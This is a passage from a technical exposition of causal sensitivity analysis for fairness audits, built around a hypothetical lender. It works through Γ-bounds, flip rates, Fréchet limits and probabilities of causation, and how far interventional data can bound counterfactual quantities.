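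Dorn and Guo prove that a single constraint, based on one quantile of the outcome at each covariate value, is enough to give the sharp bounds, even though ruling out every such contradiction seems to require infinitely many constraints. The lending example has no covariates, so the only constraint is that the shares total 100%.

They prove that the bounds are sharp for the average outcome if everyone received the treatment, the average outcome if nobody did, the average effect, and the average effect on those who received it. The last corresponds to the counterfactual criterion FACT. Their theorems do not cover the flip rate.

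The smallest possible average effect at the lender, a penalty of 1.7 points, combines the lowest possible approval rate under one setting with the highest possible rate under the other. If no single model could produce both rates, this bound would be valid but not sharp. Dorn and Guo construct a model that reaches both extremes at once, so the interval from 1.7 to 18.0 is sharp. They call this surprising because it is not expected to hold in Rosenbaum's model, for which earlier researchers needed an extra symmetry assumption.

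Dorn and Guo also show that, when outcomes follow a normal distribution, an estimate is more robust to confounding if the effect is larger or the recorded variables predict the outcome well. If those variables predict it perfectly, the average effect stays identified however large Γ is.

### The generalized model

Tan's condition applies to an attribute with two values. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, extend it to attributes with several values or a continuous range, and to several attributes at once. Schröder and colleagues base their fairness bounds on this generalized model. It limits how far the distribution of the hidden cause among people who actually have A = a can differ from its distribution when A is set to a for everyone:

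s⁻ ≤ P(U = u | A = a) / P(U = u | do(A = a)) ≤ s⁺.

Setting an applicant's group does not change their birthplace, so for the lender the denominator is the distribution of birthplace among all applicants. Tan's model is the special case in which

1/s⁺ = (1 − 1/Γ)·P(a) + 1/Γ and 1/s⁻ = (1 − Γ)·P(a) + Γ.

These two numbers are the smallest and largest weights the analyst may give each observed outcome. At Γ = 1.2, they are 0.967 and 1.04 for group 0, which makes up 80% of applicants. Multiplying group 0's 40% refusal rate by 0.967 gives 38.7%, so the highest approval rate for all applicants under A = 0 is 61.3%, as before. Group 1's weights have a wider range, from 0.867 to 1.16, because the group makes up only 20% of applicants.

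The same procedure works for outcomes that can take many values, such as the size of a loan. To find the highest possible average, the analyst gives the smaller weight to the lowest outcomes, which make up a share Γ/(1 + Γ) of those observed (54.5% at Γ = 1.2), and the larger weight to the rest. This shifts the whole distribution upwards as far as the model allows, so it also gives the highest possible value of the median and every other quantile.

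An analyst can also replace P(a) in the two formulas with another weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means no confounding. This is useful when some people's treatment is known to be unconfounded. In a simulation of this situation, Frauen and colleagues used that knowledge to reduce the width of the interval at Γ = 2 from 1.25 to 0.63.

Frauen and colleagues' bounds are sharp for continuous attributes, and for discrete ones when the chosen weight is at least P(a), as it is in Tan's model. They do not prove sharpness for treatments that change over time. The theory also covers effects through mediators if no unrecorded cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. Using data from the COVID-19 pandemic, they estimated the effect of stay-at-home orders on case growth, excluding any effect through people's mobility. The estimate stayed negative until the parameter for unrecorded causes of both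 the orders and mobility reached about 6.

*SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) applies the marginal sensitivity model to study design. It compares a study's participants with the population the results should apply to, rather than treated with untreated people. Among people with the same covariates, the two distributions may differ by at most a factor of e^γ, which is about 1.2 when γ = 0.18. Sharp bounds on the average then show how far a result could change outside the study.

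### Choosing Γ

Tan describes two ways to use the parameter. An analyst can report the breakdown value and leave readers to judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. The analyst then doesn't have to choose Γ in advance, but a breakdown value of 1.25 is not a probability and does not show whether such a cause exists. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the largest plausible Γ in advance and report the bounds up to that value. Tan warns that this can be "enormously difficult".

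Analysts often use the covariates they have measured to calibrate the parameter, and Dorn and Guo refer readers to a method by Jesse Hsu and Dylan Small for doing this. Suppose the lender recorded that 270 applicants were self-employed, and 50 of them belonged to group 1. Their odds of being in group 1 would be 50 to 220, or the overall odds divided by 1.1. Suppose also that self-employment made no difference to approval within either group, so the bounds stayed the same. An auditor might reason that a hidden cause could explain away the penalty only if it were more strongly linked to group than self-employment is, and conclude that the penalty is probably real.

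This conclusion would be right about the first lender and wrong about the third, even though their records on group and approval are identical. The link between birthplace and group has strength 2 at the first lender and 1.5 at the third, and the figures for self-employment contain no information about either strength. A comparison with recorded covariates helps only if there is reason to think the unrecorded causes are no stronger.

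Tan also cautions that the meaning of Γ depends on the covariates already in the analysis. If the first lender began recording birthplace, no confounding would remain and the right value would fall from 2 to 1. A Γ that suits one set of records may therefore be too low or needlessly high for another set from the same lender.

In *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows*, Balgi, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that parameters with no upper limit are hard to specify, and propose a correlation ρ between −1 and 1 instead. Their neural network represents the attribute and the outcome as functions of two hidden, normally distributed variables whose correlation is ρ. For each value of ρ, the fitted model gives a single average effect. An analyst can then compute the effects for a plausible range of ρ, or put a probability distribution on ρ and obtain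 one for the effect. For the lender, a correlation of about −0.14 would produce the whole gap even if group had no effect.

The method can give narrower ranges than Tan's model because, unlike Tan's, it assumes a particular form of dependence between the hidden variables, called a Gaussian copula. Balgi and colleagues report that their method worked well in experiments, but they acknowledge that no one can determine the true form of the dependence from observational data. An auditor who does not know the applicants' birthplaces needs outside knowledge to judge whether a correlation of −0.14 is plausible, just as they would for a Γ of 1.25.

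## Why does a bound on interventions leave counterfactuals open?

Suppose the auditor learned that no unrecorded cause affects both group and decision at the original lender. Γ would then be 1, and the sensitivity bounds would shrink to a single figure, so the auditor would know that belonging to group 1 lowers the approval rate by exactly 10 percentage points. The auditor still would not know the flip rate, which is the share of applicants who would have received a different decision in the other group. It could be anything from 10% to 90%.

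### Two lenders that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose two other lenders use software that prints a group label on each application, with a random 20% labelled 1 and the rest labelled 0. A now stands for this label, which is unrelated to anything else about the applicant. As before, N is everything else about the application, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The "blind" lender ignores the label and approves any application with N above 0.5. The "reversing" lender approves applications labelled 0 if N is above 0.5 and those labelled 1 if N is below 0.5, which is the rule that satisfied the counterfactual fairness equation earlier.

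| | Blind lender | Reversing lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among files labelled 0 | 400 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Approvals among files labelled 1 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Approval rate if every file carried label 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate if every file carried label 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% |

An auditor who printed the same label on every file, or changed the odds of the lottery, would see the same approval rates at both lenders. The average effect of the label is zero at each. Yet changing an applicant's label would change the decision for everyone at the reversing lender and for no one at the blind lender.

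Experiments cannot tell the two lenders apart because each applicant receives a decision under only one label, while the flip rate depends on Y_0 and Y_1 together. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) defines the distribution of such a pair by solving both altered sets of equations with the same values of the background variables, here N. If the records included N, the auditor could tell the lenders apart, because approved files labelled 1 would have high N at the blind lender and low N at the reversing one.

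Intermediate cases are just as hard to detect. A lender that applied the reversing rule to a random 30% of applicants and the blind rule to the rest would have a flip rate of 30% and the same experimental results.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that almost every structural causal model has this problem, a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Level three "collapses" to level two in a model if every other model with the same interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. The collapse of level two to level one is defined the same way. "Almost every" means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. The theorem covers models without feedback loops whose recorded variables take finitely many values.

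In the lottery example, applicants fall into four types: those the lender would approve under either label, only under label 0, only under label 1, or under neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth. An experiment measures only two numbers, the approval rate under each label, which leaves one share undetermined. The exception is a lender whose approval rate under one of the labels is 0% or 100%. If it would approve everyone under label 0, the flip rate must equal the refusal rate under label 1. These exceptions have "measure zero", meaning that someone who picked the four shares at random would have zero probability of getting such a lender, just as a dart has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

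These exceptions exist. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that level three collapses to level two in some models, whereas observational data never determine all interventional probabilities without assumptions. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls the models where level three collapses "exceptional". The word describes their place among all possible models, not how common they are among real institutions, and it is easy to imagine a lender that approves everyone in one group.

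The theorem implies only that interventional probabilities almost always leave some counterfactual undetermined, not that they do so for any particular one. In the lottery example, they do not determine the flip rate, but they do determine P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1), which equals P(Y_0 = 1) because the label is random. Some queries of this form can be computed from interventional probabilities even when there is confounding.

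The theorem also leaves room for progress through assumptions. If the auditor knew that nobody could gain approval by switching to label 1, the two approval rates would determine the flip rate. More data of the same kind cannot help. Bareinboim and colleagues note that an analyst who can express only lower-level facts cannot draw inferences about a higher level, however much data or computation is available. They connect their result to "no causes-in, no causes-out", a saying from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

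### How far approval rates limit the flip rate

The original lender approves 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. When Γ = 1, it would also approve 60% of all applicants if it treated everyone as group 0, and 50% if it treated everyone as group 1. Let p be the share of applicants it would approve whichever group they were in. Then 60% − p would get a loan only as members of group 0, 50% − p only as members of group 1, and the remaining p − 10% would not get a loan in either group.

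None of these shares can be negative, so p lies between 10% and 50%. This is a case of the Fréchet limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any two events E and F,

max{0, P(E) + P(F) − 1} ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min{P(E), P(F)}.

The flip rate is the sum of the two middle shares, or 110% − 2p. It therefore ranges from 10% to 90%.

| Share of applicants | Smallest flip rate | A value in between | Largest flip rate |
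|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in either group | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Approved only as group 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Approved only as group 1 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Refused in either group | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Flip rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In every column, the share of applicants who would lose approval by moving to group 1 is 10 points larger than the share who would gain it, so the average effect is always −10 points. Simple decision rules produce both extremes. If the lender requires N above 0.4 from group 0 and N above 0.5 from group 1, only applicants between the two thresholds would get a different decision in the other group. If it requires N above 0.4 from group 0 but N below 0.5 from group 1, everyone except those applicants would get a different decision.

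For approval rates of p_0 and p_1 under the two settings, the general limits are

|p_0 − p_1| ≤ P(Y_0 ≠ Y_1) ≤ min{p_0 + p_1, 2 − p_0 − p_1}.

The average effect thus sets a minimum for the flip rate. If the average effect is 10 points, changing group would flip the decision for at least 10% of applicants, but if it is zero, the flip rate could be zero or very high.

### Tian and Pearl's bounds

Such limits also matter when a person blames a decision on a particular cause. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, studied three measures for these disputes. In the lender example, the cause is membership of group 1 and the effect is refusal.

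The probability of necessity is P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0), the share of refused group-1 applicants whom the lender would have approved as members of group 0. The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_1 = 0 | A = 0, Y = 1), the share of approved group-0 applicants whom it would have refused as members of group 1. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0), the share of all applicants who would get a loan only as members of group 0.

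Without confounding, the bounds on PNS are

max{0, P(Y = 0 | A = 1) − P(Y = 0 | A = 0)} ≤ PNS ≤ min{P(Y = 0 | A = 1), P(Y = 1 | A = 0)}.

For the lender, this gives 10% to 50%, the same range as the "only as group 0" row above. Dividing these bounds by group 1's refusal rate of 50% puts the probability of necessity between 20% and 100%. Dividing them by group 0's approval rate of 60% puts the probability of sufficiency between 17% and 83%.

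Tian and Pearl note that courts commonly ask whether the defendant's action more probably than not caused the injury. Of the lender's 100 refused group-1 applicants, between 20 and 100 would have received a loan in group 0. For an applicant picked at random from the 100, the probability that they would have received one is between 0.2 and 1, so the auditor cannot say whether it is above one half, even with confounding ruled out.

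Tian and Pearl also derived sharp bounds for confounded settings by combining ordinary records with experimental results. Suppose an experiment revealed the two rates from the birthplace model, 62% if the lender treated everyone as group 0 and 42% if it treated everyone as group 1. The auditor would then know the total effect exactly and would no longer need Γ to bound it. But the combined data would show only that the flip rate, which is 20% in the model, is between 20% and 96%.

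The records add nothing to the experiment in this case, but sometimes they narrow the bounds. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, discuss a medical trial in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. From the trial alone, the share of patients who would recover only if treated is between 28% and 49%, and the share who would recover only if untreated is at most 21%. Adding data from an invented observational study lowers the two upper limits to 44% and 16%.

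### What Γ limits

Γ limits how much the hidden characteristics of people in group 1 can differ from those of people in group 0, whereas the flip rate compares each person's decision with the one the same person would have received in the other group. When Γ = 1, each of the four types of applicant must make up the same share of both groups, but Γ does not limit how large that share is.

The difference shows up when Γ changes. An applicant's type is itself an unrecorded characteristic, so at Γ = 1.2 Tan's condition lets each type be at most 1.2 times as common in one group as in the other. Combining this with the Fréchet limits gives the following ranges:

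| Γ | Penalty for group 1 (percentage points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% to 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.7 to 18.0 | 1.7% to 98.3% |
| 1.25 | 0 to 20 | 0% to 100% |

To reach 98.3%, suppose that 58.3% of group 0 would get a loan only as members of group 0, 40% only as members of group 1, and 1.7% as members of either group. In group 1, suppose the corresponding shares are 50%, 48% and 2%. These figures match both observed approval rates, and no share differs between the groups by more than a factor of 1.2.

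Lowering Γ from 1.2 to 1 removes all uncertainty about the average penalty but narrows the range for the flip rate only from about 97 points to 80. The remaining 80 points come from the unknown relation between Y_0 and Y_1, which Γ does not restrict.

### Are sensitivity models "interventional queries"?

Schröder and colleagues mistake an assumption for a query when they call sensitivity models "interventional queries" to support their claim that existing bounds do not apply. A query, such as the approval rate if everyone were in group 0, has a single answer in each structural causal model, whereas a sensitivity model restricts which structural models are allowed. Every structural model that satisfies the restriction has a flip rate, a direct effect and a value for every other well-defined counterfactual, so the restriction implies a range for each of them. The last column of the table above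 shows one such range.

Schröder and colleagues rely on this fact themselves. They define their upper and lower fairness bounds as the highest and lowest values of a counterfactual effect across all structural models compatible with the sensitivity model. Their review of related work also mentions a sensitivity analysis of counterfactual queries.

The slogan has some basis, because the formula for their generalized model contains do(A = a) and so refers to an intervention. But a restriction on interventions can limit counterfactuals. Random assignment, for example, excludes flip rates below 10% and above 90% at the original lender.

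Watson and Beckers provide another example. Their "soft exogeneity" condition limits how far any hidden state can move the probability of treatment from its average:

|P(A = 1 | U = u) − P(A = 1)| ≤ δ.

Like Γ, the parameter δ limits only the link between the hidden cause and the treatment. Watson and Beckers still derive sharp bounds from it for all three of Tian and Pearl's measures, given both observational and interventional data. They tested the bounds on a model fitted to data from JOBS II, a randomised trial of a job-search programme for unemployed workers in Michigan. The hidden cause was participants' depression at the start of the trial, and the outcome was their depression afterwards. With δ at its true value of about 0.0125, the intervals were about 40% narrower than without the limit on δ. At δ = 0 the formulas reduce to Tian and Pearl's bounds for unconfounded data, which still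 don't determine how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are related.

The practical warning from Schröder and colleagues is still correct. A formula for the largest and smallest values of P(Y_0 = 1) does not bound the flip rate, and renaming the result does not change that. The auditor has to find the largest and smallest values of the quantity that the fairness criterion uses.

### Three ways a bound can fail

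Different reasons can make an existing bound unsuitable for a fairness question, and each requires a different remedy. Suppose Γ = 1 at the original lender, and consider three possible reports.

| Auditor's report | What the data allow | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "The average effect is 10 points, so group changes 10% of decisions" | 10% to 90% of decisions | Bound on the wrong quantity |
| "The flip rate is between 10% and 50%" | 10% to 90% | Invalid bound |
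| "The average penalty for group 1 is between −30 and 50 points" | Exactly 10 points | Valid bound that is not sharp |

The first auditor calculated the average effect correctly, but even a better estimate of it would not answer the question about individual decisions. The second auditor chose the right quantity but counted only people who would lose approval by moving to group 1. Up to 40% might gain approval, so the interval excludes flip rates that the assumptions permit, and the second auditor needs to correct the derivation.

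The third auditor knows that between 10% and 50% of applicants would get a loan only as members of group 0, and between 0% and 40% only as members of group 1. Subtracting the extremes gives an interval for the penalty of −30 to 50 points. The interval contains the true penalty, but its endpoints combine shares that cannot occur together, because the first share is always 10 points larger than the second. This error is harmless if the wide interval already answers the question, but otherwise it can hide a penalty that the data would reveal.

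Even a valid, sharp bound can also exclude the true value if an assumption behind it is false, as the bounds at Γ = 1.2 do in the birthplace model. Watson and Beckers warn that the same can happen to their own intervals. Data can sometimes show that a value of δ is too small. When they don't, we learn only that some model with that value fits the data, and the real process may be a different one.

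### De Lara's view that the missing part is a choice

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that the analyst has to choose how a person's outcomes are related across settings when no experiment can settle it. De Lara's example is an imaginary trial in which patients receive random doses between 0 and 10. At dose t, health scores follow a normal distribution with mean 10·sin(πt/14) and variance 1. One patient, Alice, receives dose 4 and scores 5, which is 2.8 below the average for that dose. The average at dose 6 is 9.7.

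In one model, patients keep their rank when the dose changes, so Alice would again have been 2.8 below average and would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. In another, the ranks reverse, so she would have been 2.8 above average and scored 12.6. Both models predict the same distribution of scores at every dose, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either. At the original lender, the flip rate is 10% if ranks are preserved and 90% if they are reversed.

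Analysts can make this choice without noticing. A popular type of model computes each outcome as an average plus a noise term that stays the same in every setting. De Lara points out that such models always preserve ranks. Changing the coefficients changes the predicted effects of the doses but not the pairing of outcomes.

De Lara therefore proposes to specify the two parts separately. In a "canonical representation", each patient has one outcome for each dose, and the distribution of outcomes at each dose must match the experimental results. The analyst then chooses how the outcomes at different doses depend on each other. Changing this choice doesn't affect any interventional prediction. For the lender, the analyst fixes the approval rates at 60% and 50%, then chooses a value between 10% and 50% for p, the share of applicants who would be approved whichever group they were in. The method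 assumes that the background variables of different equations are independent, so it applies to the lender only when there is no unmeasured confounding.

The statistician Philip Dawid drew a more radical conclusion in 2000, calling such counterfactuals "metaphysical" and urging analysts to keep to interventions. De Lara replies that concepts such as harm and individual fairness depend on these counterfactuals, and that French law bases fairness only on the individual level.

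The auditor can determine the relation between the two decisions if the records include N, or if the lender's decision comes from a fixed program that the auditor can run twice on the same file. With only the 60% and 50% figures, the auditor has to assume that relation. Any single flip rate reported from those figures depends on the assumption, so the auditor should also report the rest of the range.

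### Decisions that involve chance

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a rule that would make this choice unnecessary for some systems. Pearl's approach attributes any remaining randomness in a decision to ignorance of hidden facts that determine what would happen to each person under each setting. Beckers objects that such facts need not exist, even in a deterministic world.

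Suppose the complete physical state of a system determines which of three outcomes occurs, but a model records only whether the system is in one particular state, S. The outcome is uncertain whenever the system is not in S. Removing that uncertainty would require adding a variable that can take different values whatever the model records, even when the system is in S. But S is a complete physical state, so it has no further details for the variable to represent. Beckers concludes that some models are irreducibly probabilistic, and that hidden variables added to make them deterministic may be mathematical inventions.

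For a model that includes every real cause of the decision, Beckers treats Y_0 and Y_1 as independent once those causes are fixed. The decision under the other setting is a fresh random draw. If group were the only cause of the lender's decisions and everything else were chance, the product rule would give

P(Y_0 = 1, Y_1 = 0) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and P(Y_0 = 0, Y_1 = 1) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The flip rate is therefore 50%. The probability of necessity is also fixed at 60%, meaning that 60% of refused group-1 applicants would have received a loan had they been in group 0. Beckers proves that a proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern gives the same values for Tian and Pearl's measures.

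Under the product rule, a high flip rate has a different meaning because it includes changes that come from chance alone. Suppose group is formally an input to the decision but the approval rate is 60% in both groups. The flip rate is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, whereas it would be zero if group were not an input at all. The probability of necessity is still 60%, because it depends only on group 0's approval rate. An auditor using this rule therefore has to compare a flip rate of 50% with the roughly 48% that would occur even if group had no effect on approval rates. Watson and Beckers acknowledge the same feature in medicine, where an ineffective treatment can still count as harming some patients, and suggest using that harm as a reference point.

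The rule also requires the analyst to know every cause of the decision. Beckers says this is most realistic for systems that people have built, such as computer programs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to language models and finds that all three levels of the hierarchy give the same probabilities when the only condition concerns the model's initial input. Counterfactual and observational questions are still different in that case, even though their numerical answers are the same.

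### What hidden causes do to the product rule

The lender's records contain only group and decision, and a hidden cause can change the 50% figure even if it is unrelated to group. Suppose half of all applications are strong and half are weak, in equal proportions in both groups. The lender approves strong applications with probability 90% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and weak ones with probability 30% and 20%. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. Applying the product rule within each category gives flip rates of 26% and 38%, or 32% on average. If the group-1 probabilities were swapped, to 20% for strong applications and 80% for weak ones, the flip rate would be 68%.

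Confounding creates the same difficulty. In the birthplace model, the lender approves 80% of city-born and 40% of country-born applicants in group 0, and 60% and 20% in group 1. If birthplace and group were the only causes and the remaining variation were chance, the flip rate would be 44%. In the original model, the remaining variation comes from N, a fixed property of the application, and the flip rate is 20%. Both models give the same observational and interventional probabilities, including those for each birthplace. An auditor can choose between 44% and 20% only by finding out whether N is a real property of the application or just chance.

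Watson and Beckers prove that, without further restrictions, models with chance allow exactly the same joint distributions of A, Y_0 and Y_1 as deterministic models. If the decision can have hidden causes, the range at Γ = 1 is therefore 10% to 90% again. With unlimited confounding, the range is 0% to 100%.

Assumptions about chance can narrow these ranges. One of Watson and Beckers' conditions, stochastic monotonicity, requires that being in group 1 never lowers the probability of refusal, whatever the hidden causes. Under this condition, their formula limits the lender's flip rate to between 10% and 54%. The rate would be 54% if group determined the decision for 10% of applicants and the other 90% had a 44% chance of refusal in either group, so most flips would be due to chance. In a deterministic model, the same condition would mean that moving to group 1 never turns a refusal into an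 approval, and the flip rate would be exactly 10%.

In the medical example, this condition reduces the largest possible share of harmed patients from 16% to 11.5%. A doctor who is willing to treat only if that largest possible share is below 14% would therefore treat with the condition but not without it.

Another condition requires every hidden state to leave some minimum uncertainty about both the treatment and the outcome. Watson and Beckers applied it to census data about the effect of a university degree on earning more than $50,000, with age as the hidden cause. Requiring all probabilities to lie between about 12% and 88% narrowed the interval for PNS from 16 percentage points to 3. They caution that this margin is optimistic, because real hidden causes are more detailed than two age groups, and including that detail would bring some probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

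## When can an interventional bound be converted into a counterfactual one?

The auditor can know the approval rate under both settings and still not know the flip rate. Another level-three quantity, P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1), is much easier to obtain. It is the share of group 1 that the lender would have approved as members of group 0, and both FACT and the spurious effect depend on it. With only two groups, the auditor can calculate it from one interventional rate and the lender's records.

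### The identity for two groups

Suppose the lender would approve 620 of its 1,000 applicants if it treated everyone as group 0. It already approves 480 members of group 0, so the other 140 approvals must go to members of group 1. That group has 200 members, so its approval rate would be 70%.

This calculation rests on the law of total probability, which splits the overall rate by group:

P(y_a') = P(y_a' | a')·P(a') + P(y_a' | a)·P(a).

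It also needs an assumption called consistency: setting A to the value a person already has does not change their decision. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives a medical version, in which people who choose a drug recover at the same rate in the treatment arm of a trial as they do outside it. Consistency makes P(y_a' | a') equal to the observed rate P(y | a'). Solving for the remaining unknown gives

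P(y_a' | a) = [P(y_a') − P(y, a')] / P(a),

where P(y, a') is the share of all applicants who belong to group a' and received decision y.

Consistency would fail at the lender if loan officers behaved differently when the group label came from an experimenter instead of the applicant's file. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) applies sensitivity analysis to this assumption too.

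### From one bound to another

P(y_a') is the only term on the right of the identity that can't be computed from the records, so a bound on it can be converted into a bound on the counterfactual rate. At Γ = 1.2, the approval rate for all applicants under A = 0 is between 58.4% and 61.33%. Subtracting 48% and dividing by 0.2 gives the range for group 1 found earlier, 52% to 66.7%. Each possible rate for all applicants corresponds to exactly one rate for group 1, so the conversion preserves the bound's validity and sharpness.

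The spurious effect is group 1's rate under A = 0 minus the 60% observed in group 0, so it lies between −8 and +6.7 percentage points. The observed gap of −10 points is the sum of the spurious effect and the effect on group 1. The effect on group 1 is therefore between −16.7 and −2 points.

Schröder and colleagues use the same identity for the spurious effect. Without covariates or mediators, their bounds reduce to

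P^±(y_0) / P(A = 1) − [1 + P(A = 0) / P(A = 1)]·P(y | A = 0),

where P^±(y_0) is the upper or lower bound on the interventional rate. For the lender, this is five times 58.4% or 61.33%, minus five times 60%, which again gives −8 and +6.7 points. For this measure and two groups, the new derivation they call for takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Why the interval for group 1 is five times as wide

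The interval for all applicants is 2.9 points wide, and the one for group 1 is 14.7. The auditor already knows the decisions for the 800 members of group 0 under A = 0, so all the uncertainty concerns the other 200 people. Averaging over all 1,000 applicants narrows the interval by a factor of five. In general, the factor is 1/P(a).

An auditor who reported the first interval as if it described group 1 would conclude that group membership lowers these applicants' scores by 8.4 to 11.3 points. The correct range is 2 to 16.7 points. The mistake makes the finding look secure when, at Γ = 1.2, it only narrowly rules out a zero effect.

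The problem is worse for small minorities. If group 1 made up only 2% of applicants, with the same approval rates, the interval for all applicants would run from 59.8% to 60.1%. Although that interval is only 0.3 percentage points wide, the rate for group 1 could still be anywhere from 52% to 66.7%. The problem is milder for large groups. The interval for group 0 under A = 1 is only 1.25 times as wide as the interval for everyone.

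### Combining an experiment with the records

A randomised experiment can replace the bound with a single value. Suppose the lender shows its officers random group labels and finds that they approve 62% of applications labelled 0. If the experiment recorded each applicant's real group, the auditor can look up the approval rate for group 1 applicants labelled 0. If it recorded only labels and decisions, the auditor can still use the identity to calculate that rate, which is 70%.

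Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, prove this result for medical treatments. They treat the option a patient or doctor would have chosen as a characteristic that exists before treatment is assigned. Ordinary records show this choice because people get the treatment chosen. Trials usually do not record it, but random assignment does not change how common each choice is, so the records and trial data together determine the recovery rate for every combination of choice and treatment.

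They apply the formula to an example from Mueller and Pearl. The trial results match those in the earlier medical example (49% recover with the drug and 21% without it) and are the same for women and men. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. The records differ by sex, and the identity supplies the last column:

| Patients | Recovered after their own choice | Would have recovered after the opposite choice |
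|---|---|---|
| Women who took the drug | 27% | 0% |
| Women who declined it | 70% | 100% |
| Men who took the drug | 70% | 0% |
| Men who declined it | 70% | 0% |

The drug would have cured every woman who declined it and no man who did. The trial alone could not show this difference.

Dawid and Senn nevertheless oppose basing treatment on counterfactuals. They argue that a doctor who does not know what a patient would have chosen should give the treatment with the higher recovery rate, since any other rule loses lives. This objection concerns future decisions, whereas an auditor examines past ones. Their proof also never uses a person's two outcomes together, because they only sort people by their choice and consider how each group would fare under one treatment.

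Dawid and Senn's practical warning is more serious for an audit. The experiment and the records must describe the same kind of people, which they consider very unlikely in medicine. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients who took lumiracoxib.

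At the lender, the identity would multiply such a mismatch by five. If the experiment took place at branches whose approval rates were 2 points lower than average, the estimate for group 1 would be 10 points too low. Sampling error in the experiment grows by the same factor.

The auditor can catch only mismatches large enough to push the experimental rate under A = 0 outside Manski's bounds of 48% and 68%. A result of 45% would imply an approval rate of −15% for group 1, so unless chance could explain it, at least one assumption must be wrong.

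### Three or more groups

Suppose that group 1 in fact consists of two groups, B and C, with 100 members each. The experiment still shows that 140 of these 200 people would have received a loan as members of group 0, but not how many of them belong to B. There is one equation and two unknowns:

0.62 = 0.48 + 0.1·P(Y_0 = 1 | B) + 0.1·P(Y_0 = 1 | C).

Either group's rate could be as low as 40% if the other's were 100%. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, give bounds for any number of groups that produce this range. With two groups, their interval shrinks to the single value given by the identity. The bounds are again widest for small groups. If B had 160 members and C had 40, B's rate would lie between 62.5% and 87.5%, while C's could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

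The average over the other groups can hide large differences between them. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a hypothetical casino with four slot machines that adjust their payouts to exploit gamblers' habits. Gamblers win 20% of the time on the machine they choose, and an inspector who assigns machines at random finds a 40% win rate on each. For any one machine, these figures imply that gamblers who would have chosen another win 46.7% of the time on average. The actual rates for the three groups of such gamblers are 30%, 50% and 60%. Each gambler could win 60% of the time on the right machine, but all four machines have the same win rate in the casino's records and the same win rate in the inspector's results.

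Forney and colleagues solve this with counterfactual randomization, in which they ask gamblers which machine they are about to play and then assign one at random. They prove that this measures every combination of intended and assigned machine, for any number of machines. An auditor cannot do this if the experimental data omit the applicants' real groups. Park and Lee (2026) observe in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined without being available to an experimenter.

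Without such an experiment, the auditor can compare each group with group 0 separately. Leaving C out of the data makes the attribute binary again, so Tan's condition at Γ = 1.2 puts B's rate between 52% and 66.7%. The auditor can do the same for C, using a different Γ if one group seems more prone to confounding.

If B's rate is between 52% and 66.7%, adding the experiment implies that C's is between 73.3% and 88%, because the two must average 70%. The lender would then refuse at most 26.7% of C under A = 0, compared with 40% of group 0, which requires a Γ of at least 1.5 for C. The data therefore rule out Γ = 1.2 holding for both B and C.

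The generalized sensitivity model allows more than two groups, but Schröder and colleagues state their main fairness theorem only for two because the formula contains a hidden rate for each additional group.

### Queries about two decisions at once

Splitting the flip rate by group and applying consistency gives

P(Y_0 ≠ Y_1) = P(Y ≠ Y_1 | A = 0)·P(A = 0) + P(Y_0 ≠ Y | A = 1)·P(A = 1).

Each term still compares a person's actual decision with the decision that person would have received in the other group, a comparison that no interventional rate includes.

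Suppose an experiment found approval rates of 62% under A = 0 and 42% under A = 1, as in the birthplace model. The identity shows that group 1's rate would rise from 50% to 70% under A = 0, and group 0's would fall from 60% to 40% under A = 1. By the Fréchet limits, a change of group would flip between 20% and 80% of decisions in group 1 and between 20% and 100% in group 0. Averaging over the whole population gives the earlier range of 20% to 96%.

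Conditioning on the decision causes the same difficulty. The lender approved 100 members of group 1 and refused 100. Under A = 0 it would have approved 140, so the number of refused applicants who would have received a loan could be anywhere from 40 to 100.

The drug example is an exception because every rate in its last column is 0% or 100%. If no one in a category would have recovered after the opposite choice, everyone in it who recovered did so because of their choice. The drug therefore changes the outcome for 28% of women and 70% of men. Dawid and Senn show that exact answers like these require a rate of 0% or 100% in every category. With slightly different records and the same trial, they can conclude only that the drug helps between 28% and 40% of patients and harms at most 12%.

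### What identification algorithms determine

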